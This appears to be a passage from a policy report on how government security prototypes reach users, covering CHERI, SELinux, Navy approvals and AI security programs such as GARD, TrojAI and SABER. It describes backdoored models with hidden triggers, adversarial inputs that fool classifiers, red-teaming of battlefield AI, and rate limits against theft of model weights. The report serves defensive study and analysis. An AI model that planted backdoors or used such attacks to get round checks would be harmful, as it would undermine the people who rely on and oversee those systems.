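| | Early transition plan | Moderate: DIU cases and DARPA's 1991 programs | Yes |
| | Written transition agreement | Mixed: the Navy had the most agreements, but a third of its expected transitions failed | Yes, if signed before work starts |
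| **Incentives** | Demand from users | Moderate: GAO's DARPA programs and the 1991 failures | Usually |
| | Shared goals among those who pay, test and use | Weak: matched the outcome in eight of nine DIU cases | Yes |
| | Benefits that clearly exceed costs | Weak: one study of joint demonstrations | Partly, since tests may change the estimate |
| | Rewards for staff who hand technology over | Weak: used at Motorola, with no comparison group | Yes |

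## Why is security technology harder to hand over than other technology?

Security technology is hardest to hand over when customers have to build it into the systems it protects. They spend money and give up speed and features, but rarely see the attacks it prevents. Government customers also need official approval before using the technology, and often need approval again after a significant change. Handover is also harder because governments keep secret some protective methods and much of what they know about attackers.

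These obstacles matter less for the data services and software behind most of the Defense Innovation Unit's cyber successes than for a new kind of processor or a guarded data center, because those require customers to change much more. The evidence here comes from US Navy network tools, two operating system projects and a British chip program, so applying it to AI security prototypes is an extrapolation.

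### The cost is visible and the prevented attacks are not

A developer can demonstrate a drone's worth on a test range, but tests of a security product show only that it stopped the attacks the testers tried. A buyer wants to know how many real attacks it would stop, and successful attacks on any one organization are usually too rare for the buyer to find out.

Suppose an AI company faces a 2 percent chance each year that someone will steal its model weights, and a new server design would halve that risk. Over ten years, the company would have an 82 percent chance of avoiding theft without the new servers and a 90 percent chance with them. Ten years without a theft would therefore give the company almost no evidence of whether the servers had helped, even though it would know exactly how much they cost.

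CHERI is a processor design that blocks many common attacks by checking how programs use memory. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, concluded that many of the significant barriers to its adoption were economic, not technical. Consumers were largely unaware of the security risks and had not been asking for more secure products. Most people who knew about CHERI were engineers, researchers or security officers, while senior managers were less aware of it.

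The researchers suggested selling CHERI to those managers as an investment that lowers equipment maintenance costs, since owners would spend less on fixing flaws. This is sensible because a company can measure what it spends on patches.

People who test security technology may not measure whether it improves security. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes a trial in which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had 15 teams from industry and universities move defense-related software to prototype CHERI computers over 12 months. The teams mostly checked that their software still worked, and none explicitly set out to make its product secure, so the trial produced much better evidence about CHERI's drawbacks than about its benefits.

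### Protection takes away speed and features

Some teams in the British trial found that their software ran more slowly. One widely used program for passing requests between computers at times handled 35 percent less traffic, and some machine learning software took longer to produce answers. Faily could not easily tell whether CHERI or the experimental board was responsible, and mistakes in moving the software may also have contributed. Demonstrations of security hardware generally face this problem, because a slow prototype can put off customers even if the finished product would be fast.

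Protective hardware also takes up space on a chip. In *CHERI Mocha*, Orensanz Martinez (2026) gives figures for a small processor core designed by lowRISC, the open-source chip organization he leads. Adding CHERI made the core 57 percent larger, and adding an ordinary form of memory protection made it 42 percent larger. A customer who already needed memory protection would therefore use about 11 percent more space by choosing CHERI, while one who had none would face the full 57 percent increase.

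DSIT's researchers thought phone makers were unlikely to adopt CHERI soon, partly because it would compete for space with features that customers want more. They were more optimistic about small devices such as industrial controllers, which are simpler and often have less existing software to update.

Security technology that stops an attack can also stop the system it protects. When a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, a CHERI processor raises an error, and the program may crash unless it handles the error. A crash is usually better than a break-in on an office computer, but in a vehicle or an aircraft it could be a safety hazard, so developers have to write and test extra code to recover from such errors.

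### Some methods are secret

A government laboratory may know how to stop an attack but be unable to describe that attack to the companies at risk. DSIT's researchers expected secrecy around defense technology to make it harder to share lessons from military uses of CHERI. Faily's account of the trial contains small signs of this difficulty. Two colleagues who made substantial contributions asked not to be named because their work was sensitive, and commercial restrictions prevented Faily from quoting the teams' reports.

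Governments can get around the problem by supplying a sealed product without explaining how it works. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has long certified encryption devices that companies build for government users and that contain secret algorithms. This works when the customer trusts the agency and uses the device as supplied. A sealed device would be less useful to an AI company that wanted to change the design, sell its services abroad or check for itself that the device contained no hidden access.

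Secrecy matters more at higher levels of security. An AI company does not need classified knowledge to adopt strong passwords or keep good access logs. But stopping attacks by the most capable states may require defenses against techniques that nobody has made public, and using such a defense may reveal that the government knows about the technique. Governments may therefore be least willing to share the prototypes that companies would find hardest to build themselves.

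### Approval covers one configuration

An authorization to operate applies to a particular system with particular protections. If the system changes enough, the official who accepted its risks has to reconsider them. RAND's *Rapid Acquisition and Fielding for Information Assurance and Cyber Security*, a 2012 study for the US Navy, shows how long this can take.

RAND studied the Navy office that buys tools for defending its computer networks. Because viruses and worms change quickly, the office wanted to release new software every six months. Developers needed about four of those months, which left two for testing and approval. The approval process worked as follows:

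1. During development, the program writes a plan that describes the system, its protections and how engineers will test them.
2. The program's parent command holds a meeting with representatives of two officials. One is the certifying authority, who judges whether the program has described the risks accurately. The other is the authorizing official, who decides whether to accept them. The representatives approve the plan, and a program that skips this step may later have to redesign its system.
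3. Engineers test the protections, and a validator checks the results and assesses the remaining risk.
4. The program submits its results, and the officials' representatives review them.
5. The representatives meet again and vote on whether the system can go forward.
6. The certifying authority signs a letter confirming that the risk assessment matches the test results.
7. The authorizing official decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if so, signs the authorization to operate.

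RAND used interviews and the Navy's own records to estimate how long the last five steps took.

| Step | Shortest (working days) | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 7 | 20 | 28 |
| Review of the results | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Vote | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certifying authority's letter | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| Authorizing official's decision | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 27 | 54 | 98 |

The review took 15 days because the Navy's rules required programs to submit their results that far ahead of the vote. The average times add up to almost 11 weeks, so a typical approval would have taken more than two months. RAND found that even programs with effective approval strategies took about three months.

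The main bottleneck was the vote. The command that organized the meetings had cut them from eight a week to six because the certifying authority had too few staff. It handled requests in the order they arrived, so a tool for stopping a new attack could wait behind a routine renewal. In 2008 the Navy had reduced the process from 28 steps to nine, which helped, but the staff shortage remained.

The approval process suited systems that rarely changed, since an approval usually lasted three years. A tool with a major update every six months could need six approvals in that period. RAND advised designers to plan for making later changes through software patches, which were less likely to require a new approval. One program with its own test facility released new capabilities every three months.

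The Navy could also approve changes much faster when it chose to. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, it needed to add communications equipment to an approved system, which would normally have required a new approval. The program's staff discussed the change by phone with the authorizing official's representatives, and the official then signed a letter allowing it without the tests, the review, the vote or the certifying authority's letter. RAND noted that such exceptions were rare and that giving one program priority disrupted the approval of others.

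Security tools for ships then had to go through a separate process for changing the ship. For the Navy's main network defense program, this process took an average of 17.6 months across 15 cases. Physical installation took 1.9 of those months, and the rest was paperwork and waiting. A program can therefore finish its prototype, pass its security tests and still need more than a year to get it onto a ship.

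These figures come from a handful of programs, and DOD replaced this approval process in 2014. But agencies still test a system, have someone assess the results and ask an official to accept the risk. AI systems could strain that process even more than the Navy's tools did, since their owners may want to replace the model every few months.

Technology built from many outside components can also lack the documents needed for approval. Faily found that some of the open-source software CHERI depends on came without the records of requirements, design and testing that aviation safety standards demand. A company that wanted to use CHERI in an aircraft would have to produce those records itself or wait for someone else to do it.

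### A top security rating without a market

In the 1980s, the DOD graded the security of commercial computer systems from D to A1. An A1 system needed a formal design and mathematical evidence that the design enforced its security rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest US computer makers, spent much of the decade building a system to that standard for its VAX computers.

*A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (Karger, Zurko et al., 1991) describes a kernel, a small program that controlled the hardware and divided one computer into several virtual machines isolated from each other. An agency could have run secret and unclassified work on the same computer instead of buying two. Digital, which developed the kernel, took care to preserve what users already had. The virtual machines ran the company's standard operating systems, and the kernel was fast enough for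 its developers to do much of their own work on it.

Digital canceled the product in 1990, before selling any. People who worked on it have since blamed low expected sales and export controls. The government had defined the A1 rating but had not committed to buying enough A1 systems to cover the cost of developing one.

Digital's experience shows that a working design, good performance and a demanding government standard may not be enough for deployment. The company paid for the project and owned the result, so there was no difficult handover between organizations. It ended the project because it did not expect enough customers.

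### How SELinux spread

SELinux began as NSA research and now runs on a huge number of computers and phones. It adds rules to the Linux operating system that limit what each program may do. If an attacker takes over a web server, for example, SELinux can stop it from reading files the server doesn't need.

The NSA released the code in December 2000 under an open-source license, so anyone could inspect, change and use it for free. This also avoided the secrecy problem, since companies did not have to trust a product from an intelligence agency that they couldn't inspect.

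Several groups had competing ideas about Linux security, and in 2001 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, asked for a general interface that would let users choose among them. Developers built one, the NSA's team adapted its code, SELinux, to it, and SELinux became part of the main version of Linux in 2003. Users could leave it off.

SELinux's early rules blocked things that ordinary programs needed to do. Red Hat, a company that sells a supported version of Linux, responded with looser rules that confined only selected programs, mostly network services. It began shipping SELinux in its main business product in 2005. Google later applied SELinux throughout Android, making it mandatory for all programs in the 2014 version. SELinux gave Red Hat a product it could offer to security-conscious government customers and Google another barrier between malicious apps and the rest of the phone.

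The handover of SELinux worked partly because other organizations could take over the work. The NSA paid for the original research, and companies with their own reasons to use SELinux paid to make it practical. Even though the software was free, three years passed between the NSA's release and its inclusion in Linux, and another 11 before Android required it everywhere.

### CHERI and Morello

CHERI is an example of a security prototype that needs new chips. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, began work on it in 2010 with DARPA funding. In an ordinary computer, a program finds data using a pointer, a number that gives a location in memory. An attacker who can corrupt a pointer may be able to read secrets or take control of the program. CHERI pointers also record which area of memory the program may use and what it may do there. The processor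 checks this information each time the program uses a pointer and rejects pointers that the program has forged.

The protection is appealing because existing software written in C and C++, two languages prone to these errors, can use it after only small changes. One team in the British trial moved a library of 216,650 lines by adding ten lines and changing 39. But finding the lines to change could take a long time, and missing tools, out-of-date instructions or unstable software slowed many teams.

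Supporters say CHERI could address up to 70 percent of common vulnerabilities. Faily considers such claims open to dispute, since CHERI's default settings appear to address only two of the ten most serious types of software weakness on a standard list. CHERI could also address the top-ranked weakness, but that would probably require changing more existing software.

The British government paid for the step from research to working hardware. According to *Digital security by design* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, a UKRI program put in £70 million from 2019 and later added £13.5 million. Industry contributed a recognized £270 million. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge collaborates with Arm to improve computer security* gave £117 million as the most the funders expected, less than half that amount. This money was for research and development,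 so it does not show that companies were buying CHERI products.

Arm, the British company whose processor designs run most phones, built the prototype, a computer board called Morello. The program lent or gave boards to companies and universities and spent £13 million on five demonstrations, including one by an online retailer and one by a gas network. The demonstrations were meant to break a deadlock that DSIT's researchers describe, in which hardware makers will not build chips that have no software and developers will not write software for chips that do not exist.

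Morello never became a commercial product. *Progress of the Alliance* (Eftimakis, 2025) reports that Arm produced a limited number of boards, the program ended in 2025, and the CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the technology, took over the leftover boards that October. But the teams in the defense trial found that CHERI's tools were unusually good at exposing memory errors. One team suggested testing software on Morello even if it would later run on ordinary chips, which would make the board useful without anyone deploying CHERI.

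CHERI has gone further than Morello, mostly in much smaller chips. Microsoft developed a version for embedded devices, the simple computers inside other products, and SCI Semiconductor, a British startup, used it in a commercial chip. In November 2025, a CHERIoT developer wrote in CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would start in 2026. SCI Semiconductor raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026).

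Larger processors are further behind. lowRISC has published an open design that could run a full operating system, but it was still looking for partners to manufacture the design when it published *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*. An AI company could therefore experiment with CHERI but would struggle to find a server processor that uses it.

CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026*, the best overview of the technology's current position, found that most use was still in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, and that hardware was maturing more slowly than software. The remaining barriers included a shortage of production chips, incomplete standards, gaps in certification and limited commercial demand. Because the Alliance exists to promote CHERI, its admission of limited demand is more convincing than its optimism about the future.

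### What separated the three

| | VAX security kernel | SELinux | CHERI and Morello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Digital | The NSA, then companies that used Linux | DARPA, then the UK government and industry |
| Who owned the result | Digital | Anyone could use and change it under an open-source license | Arm built Morello, and other organizations make their own CHERI designs |
| What an adopter gained | One computer for work at several levels of secrecy | Limits on what a hijacked program could do | Protection from many memory errors in existing software |
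| Main cost to an adopter | Buying a specialized system | Writing rules that did not break programs | New chips and adapted software |
| Result | Canceled before sale | In routine use | Mostly trials, with the first commercial chips |

SELinux's open license helped its adoption but does not fully explain it, because some CHERI designs are also open. The bigger difference is that a company could copy SELinux for free, try it on a few machines and switch it off if it caused problems. To use CHERI, someone has to pay to manufacture a chip before knowing how many customers will want it. Three well-known cases cannot prove this, but they suggest that software prototypes for protecting AI systems are more likely to be adopted than new processors or buildings.

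Ownership affected who could continue a project. When Digital lost interest in the VAX kernel, no other organization could easily have taken it over. The end of Morello mattered less because Cambridge, Microsoft, lowRISC and several startups were also working on CHERI. A government that pays for an AI security prototype could get similar protection by requiring the developer to publish the design or license it to others, though this might make the project less attractive to companies hoping to profit from it.

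### Paying for the handover

Governments have tried to deal with these obstacles by funding the handover as well as the research. The US Department of Homeland Security started its Transition to Practice program in 2012 to find users for security tools developed with federal money. The program arranged pilots and showed the tools to companies and investors. In *Crossing the "Valley of Death"* (2013), Douglas Maughan, who ran the department's cybersecurity research, and three colleagues argued that sponsors should plan for adoption from the start and continue to support a technology after the research ends.

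Such programs can make a tool better known and pay for early trials. They help less with approvals, secrecy or a customer's doubts that the benefit is worth the cost. The British trial also showed that support has to include routine work such as writing instructions and fixing development tools, since almost every team lost time to poor documentation.

The UK is now trying the same approach with CHERI. DSIT funds a program to track its adoption around the world (Finney, 2026, *CHERI Adoption Programme*), and UKRI has announced up to £21 million more to help put it into products (*£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*). In 2024, DSIT's researchers also advised the government to recommend or require memory safety in its purchasing. This would address the problem of invisible benefits more directly than another demonstration, since a supplier without the protection could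 lose a contract. Two years later, the CHERI Alliance still listed signals from government buyers among the things that could speed up adoption.

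## What became of the AI security programs governments have already run?

Only one of four well-known US government programs on AI security has publicly handed its work to an office that paid to continue it. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) studied inputs that trick models, and its test software went to DOD's central AI office. A second program, which looked for hidden backdoors, ended with no publicly known user. The third was a contest to build AI that repairs software, and it released code for anyone to use. The fourth attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses and has not published results. There is no public evidence that any of the four reached deployment, but DOD and the intelligence agencies could be using some of the results without announcing it.

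These programs are the closest thing to a track record for AI security prototypes, but none tried to protect model weights from theft or built a secure data center. They mostly produced software, datasets and test methods, which are probably easier to hand over than a new chip or a guarded building.

### GARD and deceptive inputs

Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office behind GARD, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that an attacker could design a sticker that makes an image-recognition model mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA thought existing defenses against such attacks were brittle because researchers had designed them for one attack at a time and tested them poorly.

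DARPA's total spending on GARD is hard to establish. Intel, which led one GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its part as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. DOD requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's last year, and nothing for fiscal 2025.

The main product was Armory, a test bed built by Two Six Technologies (formerly Two Six Labs). A user chooses a model, a dataset, an attack and a defense. Armory measures the model's accuracy on normal data, on data altered by the attack, and on the altered data with the defense switched on. Comparing the three results shows how much the attack reduces accuracy and how much of the loss the defense recovers. All the attacks and defenses share a standard format, so a researcher can swap one for another.

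Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM began in 2018 and gave to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. GARD paid IBM to develop ART further, and in 2021 DARPA hoped to turn it into "a definitive standard for users".

Turek said in March 2024 that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which DOD set up in 2022 to spread AI across the department. He thought CDAO was a natural transition partner because it could share the tools with all of DOD. Turek also said GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses, but the reported remarks included no test results.

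In 2023, Two Six Labs copied Armory's code for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that makes tools for testing AI models. The company then rebuilt the software so thoroughly that it released the result under a new name, armory-library, to replace the original (*Armory open-source strategy*). JATIC also gained HEART, a selection of ART's tools with guides and a simple interface for DOD testers (*Introduction to HEART*).

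This counts as a transition, because a DOD office took on the technology and paid for more work. The timing probably helped, since Two Six started working for JATIC while GARD was still running. The code never went without a funder, and the engineers who adapted it already knew it well. Most of the defense prototypes that stalled for lack of money had neither advantage.

It is less clear how many people use the resulting software. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects, lists both versions and compiled the two listings at different times.

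| | Original Armory (Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*) | Successor (Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code in the past year | 0 | 73 |
| People who made the changes | 0 | 3 |
| Downloads in the past month | 227 | 61 |

The retired version had almost four times as many downloads as its replacement, armory-library, perhaps because old scripts kept fetching the retired one. Neither number is a good measure of use inside DOD, since JATIC planned to keep its own copy on a separate server. Three developers were maintaining armory-library, but it still required ART version 1.15.1. The latest ART release was 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*.

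CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still listed JATIC in July 2026. On November 13, DOD renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programs will continue "uninterrupted", but it names only Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform, and the War Data Platform. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office has since removed information about its priorities and structure from its website, and that DOD would not confirm who runs Maven. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether JATIC still has funding or which DOD programs use it, though this isn't evidence that the office has canceled JATIC.

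### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) to find backdoors, or hidden triggers, in finished models. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted "easily integrable software" that engineers could run on a model before deploying it, even if they had never seen its training data.

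IARPA asked for proposals in May 2019, and work started in 2020. IARPA planned a two-year program but extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and ways of removing backdoors. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the four research teams. IARPA's program page has no budget figure.

To test backdoor detectors, NIST trained sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and kept the test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which estimated the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. One of the main scores was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The results went on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. The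 tests began with image classifiers in 2020 and had reached large language models by April 2024.

Researchers settled on two methods:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's learned numbers without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector has similar models for comparison.
- **Trigger inversion** works backward to find an input that would set off the backdoor. It takes much more computing, but it was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

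In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, also reports tests of these detectors on 12 other language models, whose backdoors worked less than 95 percent of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This weakness is realistic because an attacker who can trigger a backdoor many times doesn't need it to work every time. In the August 2023 round on question-answering models, though, a similar change typically lowered a detector's score by less than 0.05.

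The program's detectors that worked on images often failed on text until the teams did a lot more work. Some clean models had accidental weaknesses that resembled backdoors, which caused false alarms. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain it was gone. NIST also warns that a detector's leaderboard score applies only to the dataset it was tested on.

TrojAI's intended users were engineers in the intelligence agencies, but Reese and colleagues discuss the program's impact on government and industry without naming an agency or company that runs the detectors. An intelligence agency might well keep such use secret, so it is unknown whether any agency uses them. The public results are datasets, the leaderboard and many research papers. Reese and colleagues say the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, although they had hoped to involve more outside researchers.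 They felt TrojAI was "ending too soon" and said that other DARPA and IARPA programs were looking to continue its work.

### SABER and attacks on battlefield AI

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program tests how well attacks on AI work outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had mostly tried such attacks under unusually controlled conditions, and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. The risk to military AI was therefore largely unknown.

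DARPA started funding defenses in GARD several years before it began measuring how much danger the attacks posed in the field. A program office deciding whether to adopt a GARD defense would have known roughly what it cost but not how much risk it removed. This helps explain why a tool like Armory might struggle to find users.

SABER's main product is meant to be a red team, a group that plays the attacker, along with the tools and methods it needs. The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, described the plan in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The program would last about two years, in four stages:

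1. DARPA spends four months settling the plan and the experiments.
2. Over nine months, the red team takes part in four exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, and its members improve their methods after each test.
3. The team repeats the process with drones.
4. DARPA reviews the lessons and writes down the tactics that worked.

Bastian wanted the red team to examine whole systems, including sensors, data links and the surrounding environment, because earlier work had focused too much on the model.

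He said that military interest was high and named several partners, including U.S. Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and DOD's office for operational testing. But he did not say which of them would pay for the red team after DARPA's money ended. If none did, the team would disperse after the final stage, leaving DOD with only written tactics.

It is too early to judge DARPA's SABER program. DARPA was still answering bidders' questions in April 2025, so a two-year program would finish in 2027 at the earliest. The program page lists no budget or results.

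### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, has the best publicly available data. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which find flaws in software and write repairs without human help. DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal agency that funds medical research, because hospitals depend on vulnerable software. DARPA (2024) reported total prize money of $29.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 worth of access to their models for the final.

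The organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, and the systems searched for them. Systems earned more for repairing flaws quickly and reporting accurately.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37 percent) | 54 of 63 (86 percent) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25 percent) | 43 of 63 (68 percent) |
| Unplanned real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

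The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early news stories gave lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

The 18 real flaws are better evidence of what the systems could do for a software maintainer, because nobody had planted them. The teams fixed 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time.

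DARPA also reported an average cost of $152 per task, counting each successful piece of work, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a repair, as a task. All the teams together spent $359,000 on computing and model use in the final round (*DARPA's AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*), or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct flaws they repaired, planted and real. The cost per repaired flaw is a better guide to the price of the contest's results than the cost per task, though it may overstate what one team would spend, since several teams often worked on the same flaw.

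The contest had no single transition partner. DARPA hoped that software maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure would adopt the systems, and finalists had to release their code to collect prizes. Four of the seven released theirs on the day of the results, and DARPA said the others would follow within weeks. DARPA and its health partner also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into real software. That is about 5 percent of the original prize money, which is little given how many security tools have failed at the integration stage.

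There is little evidence of adoption since then. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said in August 2025 that skeptics had become "advocates and adopters", but DARPA's announcement did not name any. There appears to be no public list of maintainers who run one of the seven systems, or of the projects that benefited from the integration prizes. *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the contest, describes the final as the largest evaluation of its kind and credits the teams with advances. It also describes unsolved limitations and offers advice for deploying such systems, which suggests that most deployment had yet to happen.

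Commercial AI tools have very probably overtaken the contest systems as they stood in August 2025. The teams built those systems around commercial language models, and the suppliers have since released much stronger ones. A maintainer could now ask a new model to look for flaws without installing a research system. But no public test appears to have compared the new models with the contest systems on the same software. Some parts of the contest systems, such as the tools that confirm a flaw is real, could remain useful with a newer model inside.

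### Published code and code in use

Publishing code is much easier than getting people to depend on it. Published code can go unmaintained for years, and even a well-maintained tool may have only a few researchers as users.

| Program | What is public | Evidence that someone maintains it | Evidence that someone uses it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Armory and improvements to ART | Three developers on Armory's successor, and regular ART releases | DOD's JATIC program adopted both | Ended, and JATIC's current funding is unclear |
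| TrojAI | Datasets, leaderboard and papers | NIST hosted the leaderboard during the program | Researchers use the datasets, but no agency has said it uses the detectors | Ended, with a final report in January 2026 |
| SABER | Program description | Not yet applicable | None public | Probably still running |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Four systems at first, with three more promised | No public overview | No adopters named by DARPA | Ended, and results of the integration prizes are unclear |

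ART appears to have had the most success outside government. Cankurt counted 5,900 stars for ART on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects that interest them, compared with 18 for Armory's successor. Stars are a crude measure, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in interest. ART also had an owner before DARPA got involved and a foundation to look after it when GARD ended. SELinux, the NSA's open-source security software, spread in a similar way once Red Hat and Google had their own reasons to work on it.

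This makes it hard to tell how much GARD contributed to ART's success. ART might have become popular without DARPA's money, though perhaps with fewer features. Still, improving a tool that already has users seems a reasonable approach for a government that wants its work to last. Armory started without users, and its main user was another government program.

### When models change faster than programs

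AI security prototypes are especially likely to become obsolete because the systems they protect can change before the prototypes are ready. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers. By the time the program studied large language models, companies were building ones with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models, or AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

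TrojAI was delayed partly because its researchers needed to inspect models' weights, and AI companies kept the weights of their best models secret. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI could start on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. The language model round in which four teams got perfect scores came 14 months later. A government program that studies finished models from the outside will usually have this problem unless companies let it test their newest models directly.

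Reese and colleagues concluded that model growth was outpacing the development of defenses, and that large language models made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The budget process would have widened the gap. If a DOD office had seen the perfect scores in the summer of 2024 and asked that winter for money to buy a detector, the money could have arrived in October 2026 at the earliest under the usual cycle, for a tool that researchers had tested on models from 2024 or before.

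Obsolescence may not be why TrojAI's detectors have no known users. They were also unreliable outside the conditions of each test, and IARPA did not publicly name an office that had agreed to take them over. Either problem could have kept agencies from adopting them even if AI had not advanced.

Some users also need protection for older kinds of AI. A military drone may rely on an image-recognition model that is very small by current standards, and the armed forces could keep it in service for years. DARPA's SABER program covers only models that classify or detect things, as DARPA told a bidder who asked about language models (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025). Bastian saw this as an advantage because companies were already testing language models but not the older types of machine learning built into battlefield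 systems. Commercial products are less likely to overtake the work of a narrow program like this.

The public also doesn't always lose when a government tool becomes obsolete. If a maintainer fixes flaws with a commercial tool instead of one from the AI Cyber Challenge, the software still becomes safer, which was DARPA's goal. DARPA might deserve some credit for the commercial tools, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied technical help and could see what the teams achieved with their models. But nobody appears to have measured whether the contest influenced the companies' products, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to build such tools anyway.

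The programs suggest a few ways to limit the problem. The AI Cyber Challenge gave its finalists a year between rounds to improve their systems, and the share of planted flaws they found rose from 37 to 86 percent, though the tests were not identical. SABER's plan is about half as long as GARD's. JATIC's arrangement with Two Six may be the most useful model for a finished prototype, because the company promised a new version every quarter, which let DOD pay for software that kept changing. However, the old version of ART inside that software shows that a tool under contract can still fall behind.

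## Would AI companies adopt a data center design proved in a government demonstration?

AI companies probably would not move their main commercial services into a data center built to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, just because a government demonstration showed it worked. They would give up quick updates and easy access for their staff, while most of the benefit of preventing a theft would go to other people. They are more likely to adopt parts of the design, or to use all of it for a few models they don't sell to the public. A demonstration would matter more if a law, a purchasing rule or a serious theft later gave them a reason to act.

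No AI company has publicly faced this choice, so the evidence comes from the proposals, how companies work now, and older cases such as the VAX security kernel, which Digital canceled because it expected too few buyers.

### Three proposals

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national effort lasting two to three years. Alongside the pilot data centers, the NSA, U.S. Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter using the methods of a hostile state. The pilots would also provide emergency housing for models that turned out, after training, to be critical to protect. Nevo calls the aim "optionality", meaning that the country could reach SL5 quickly if it had to. He does not assume that companies would adopt the technology voluntarily, and he leaves open whether the government would require them to, pay them to, or do neither. Agencies could use the technology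 on models they receive from companies.

RAND's secure inference data center (SIDC) is a more specific design. It divides the facility's systems into strictly separated partitions, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically reach the rest. Data diodes, which are hardware links that carry information in only one direction, prevent a thief from sending weights out through the links that bring requests in. Answers still have to leave the facility, so RAND wants engineers to prove mathematically that the protocols for passing data between partitions work as intended. The design omits every nonessential feature.

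RAND acknowledges that the SIDC's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not propose that companies use it to run their commercial services.

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft SL5 standard, wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows six months and aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. It covers training and research as well as inference. A company would run its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Systems could access the weights only inside "weight enclaves" on that network, where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run.

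The best evidence of company interest comes from the Task Force's work. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, though they add that this does not imply endorsement. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the Task Force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with AI companies. The Defense Innovation Unit's projects did better when a partner committed early, so involving companies in the design may work better than showing them a finished building. Even so, companies may help design a prototype and still decide not to move into one, which is a much larger commitment.

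### What companies would have to give up

The first problem is sending answers out of the data center fast enough. Thiergart and colleagues would limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be practical. If the weights fill 5 terabytes and the company wants a theft through this link to take at least a year, it would have to cap the link at about 160 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows 40,000 tokens a second, enough for about 800 people receiving answers at 50 tokens a second. The company could build more enclaves, but each would hold another copy of the weights. An attacker inside ten of them could take a tenth of the model from each in about five weeks.

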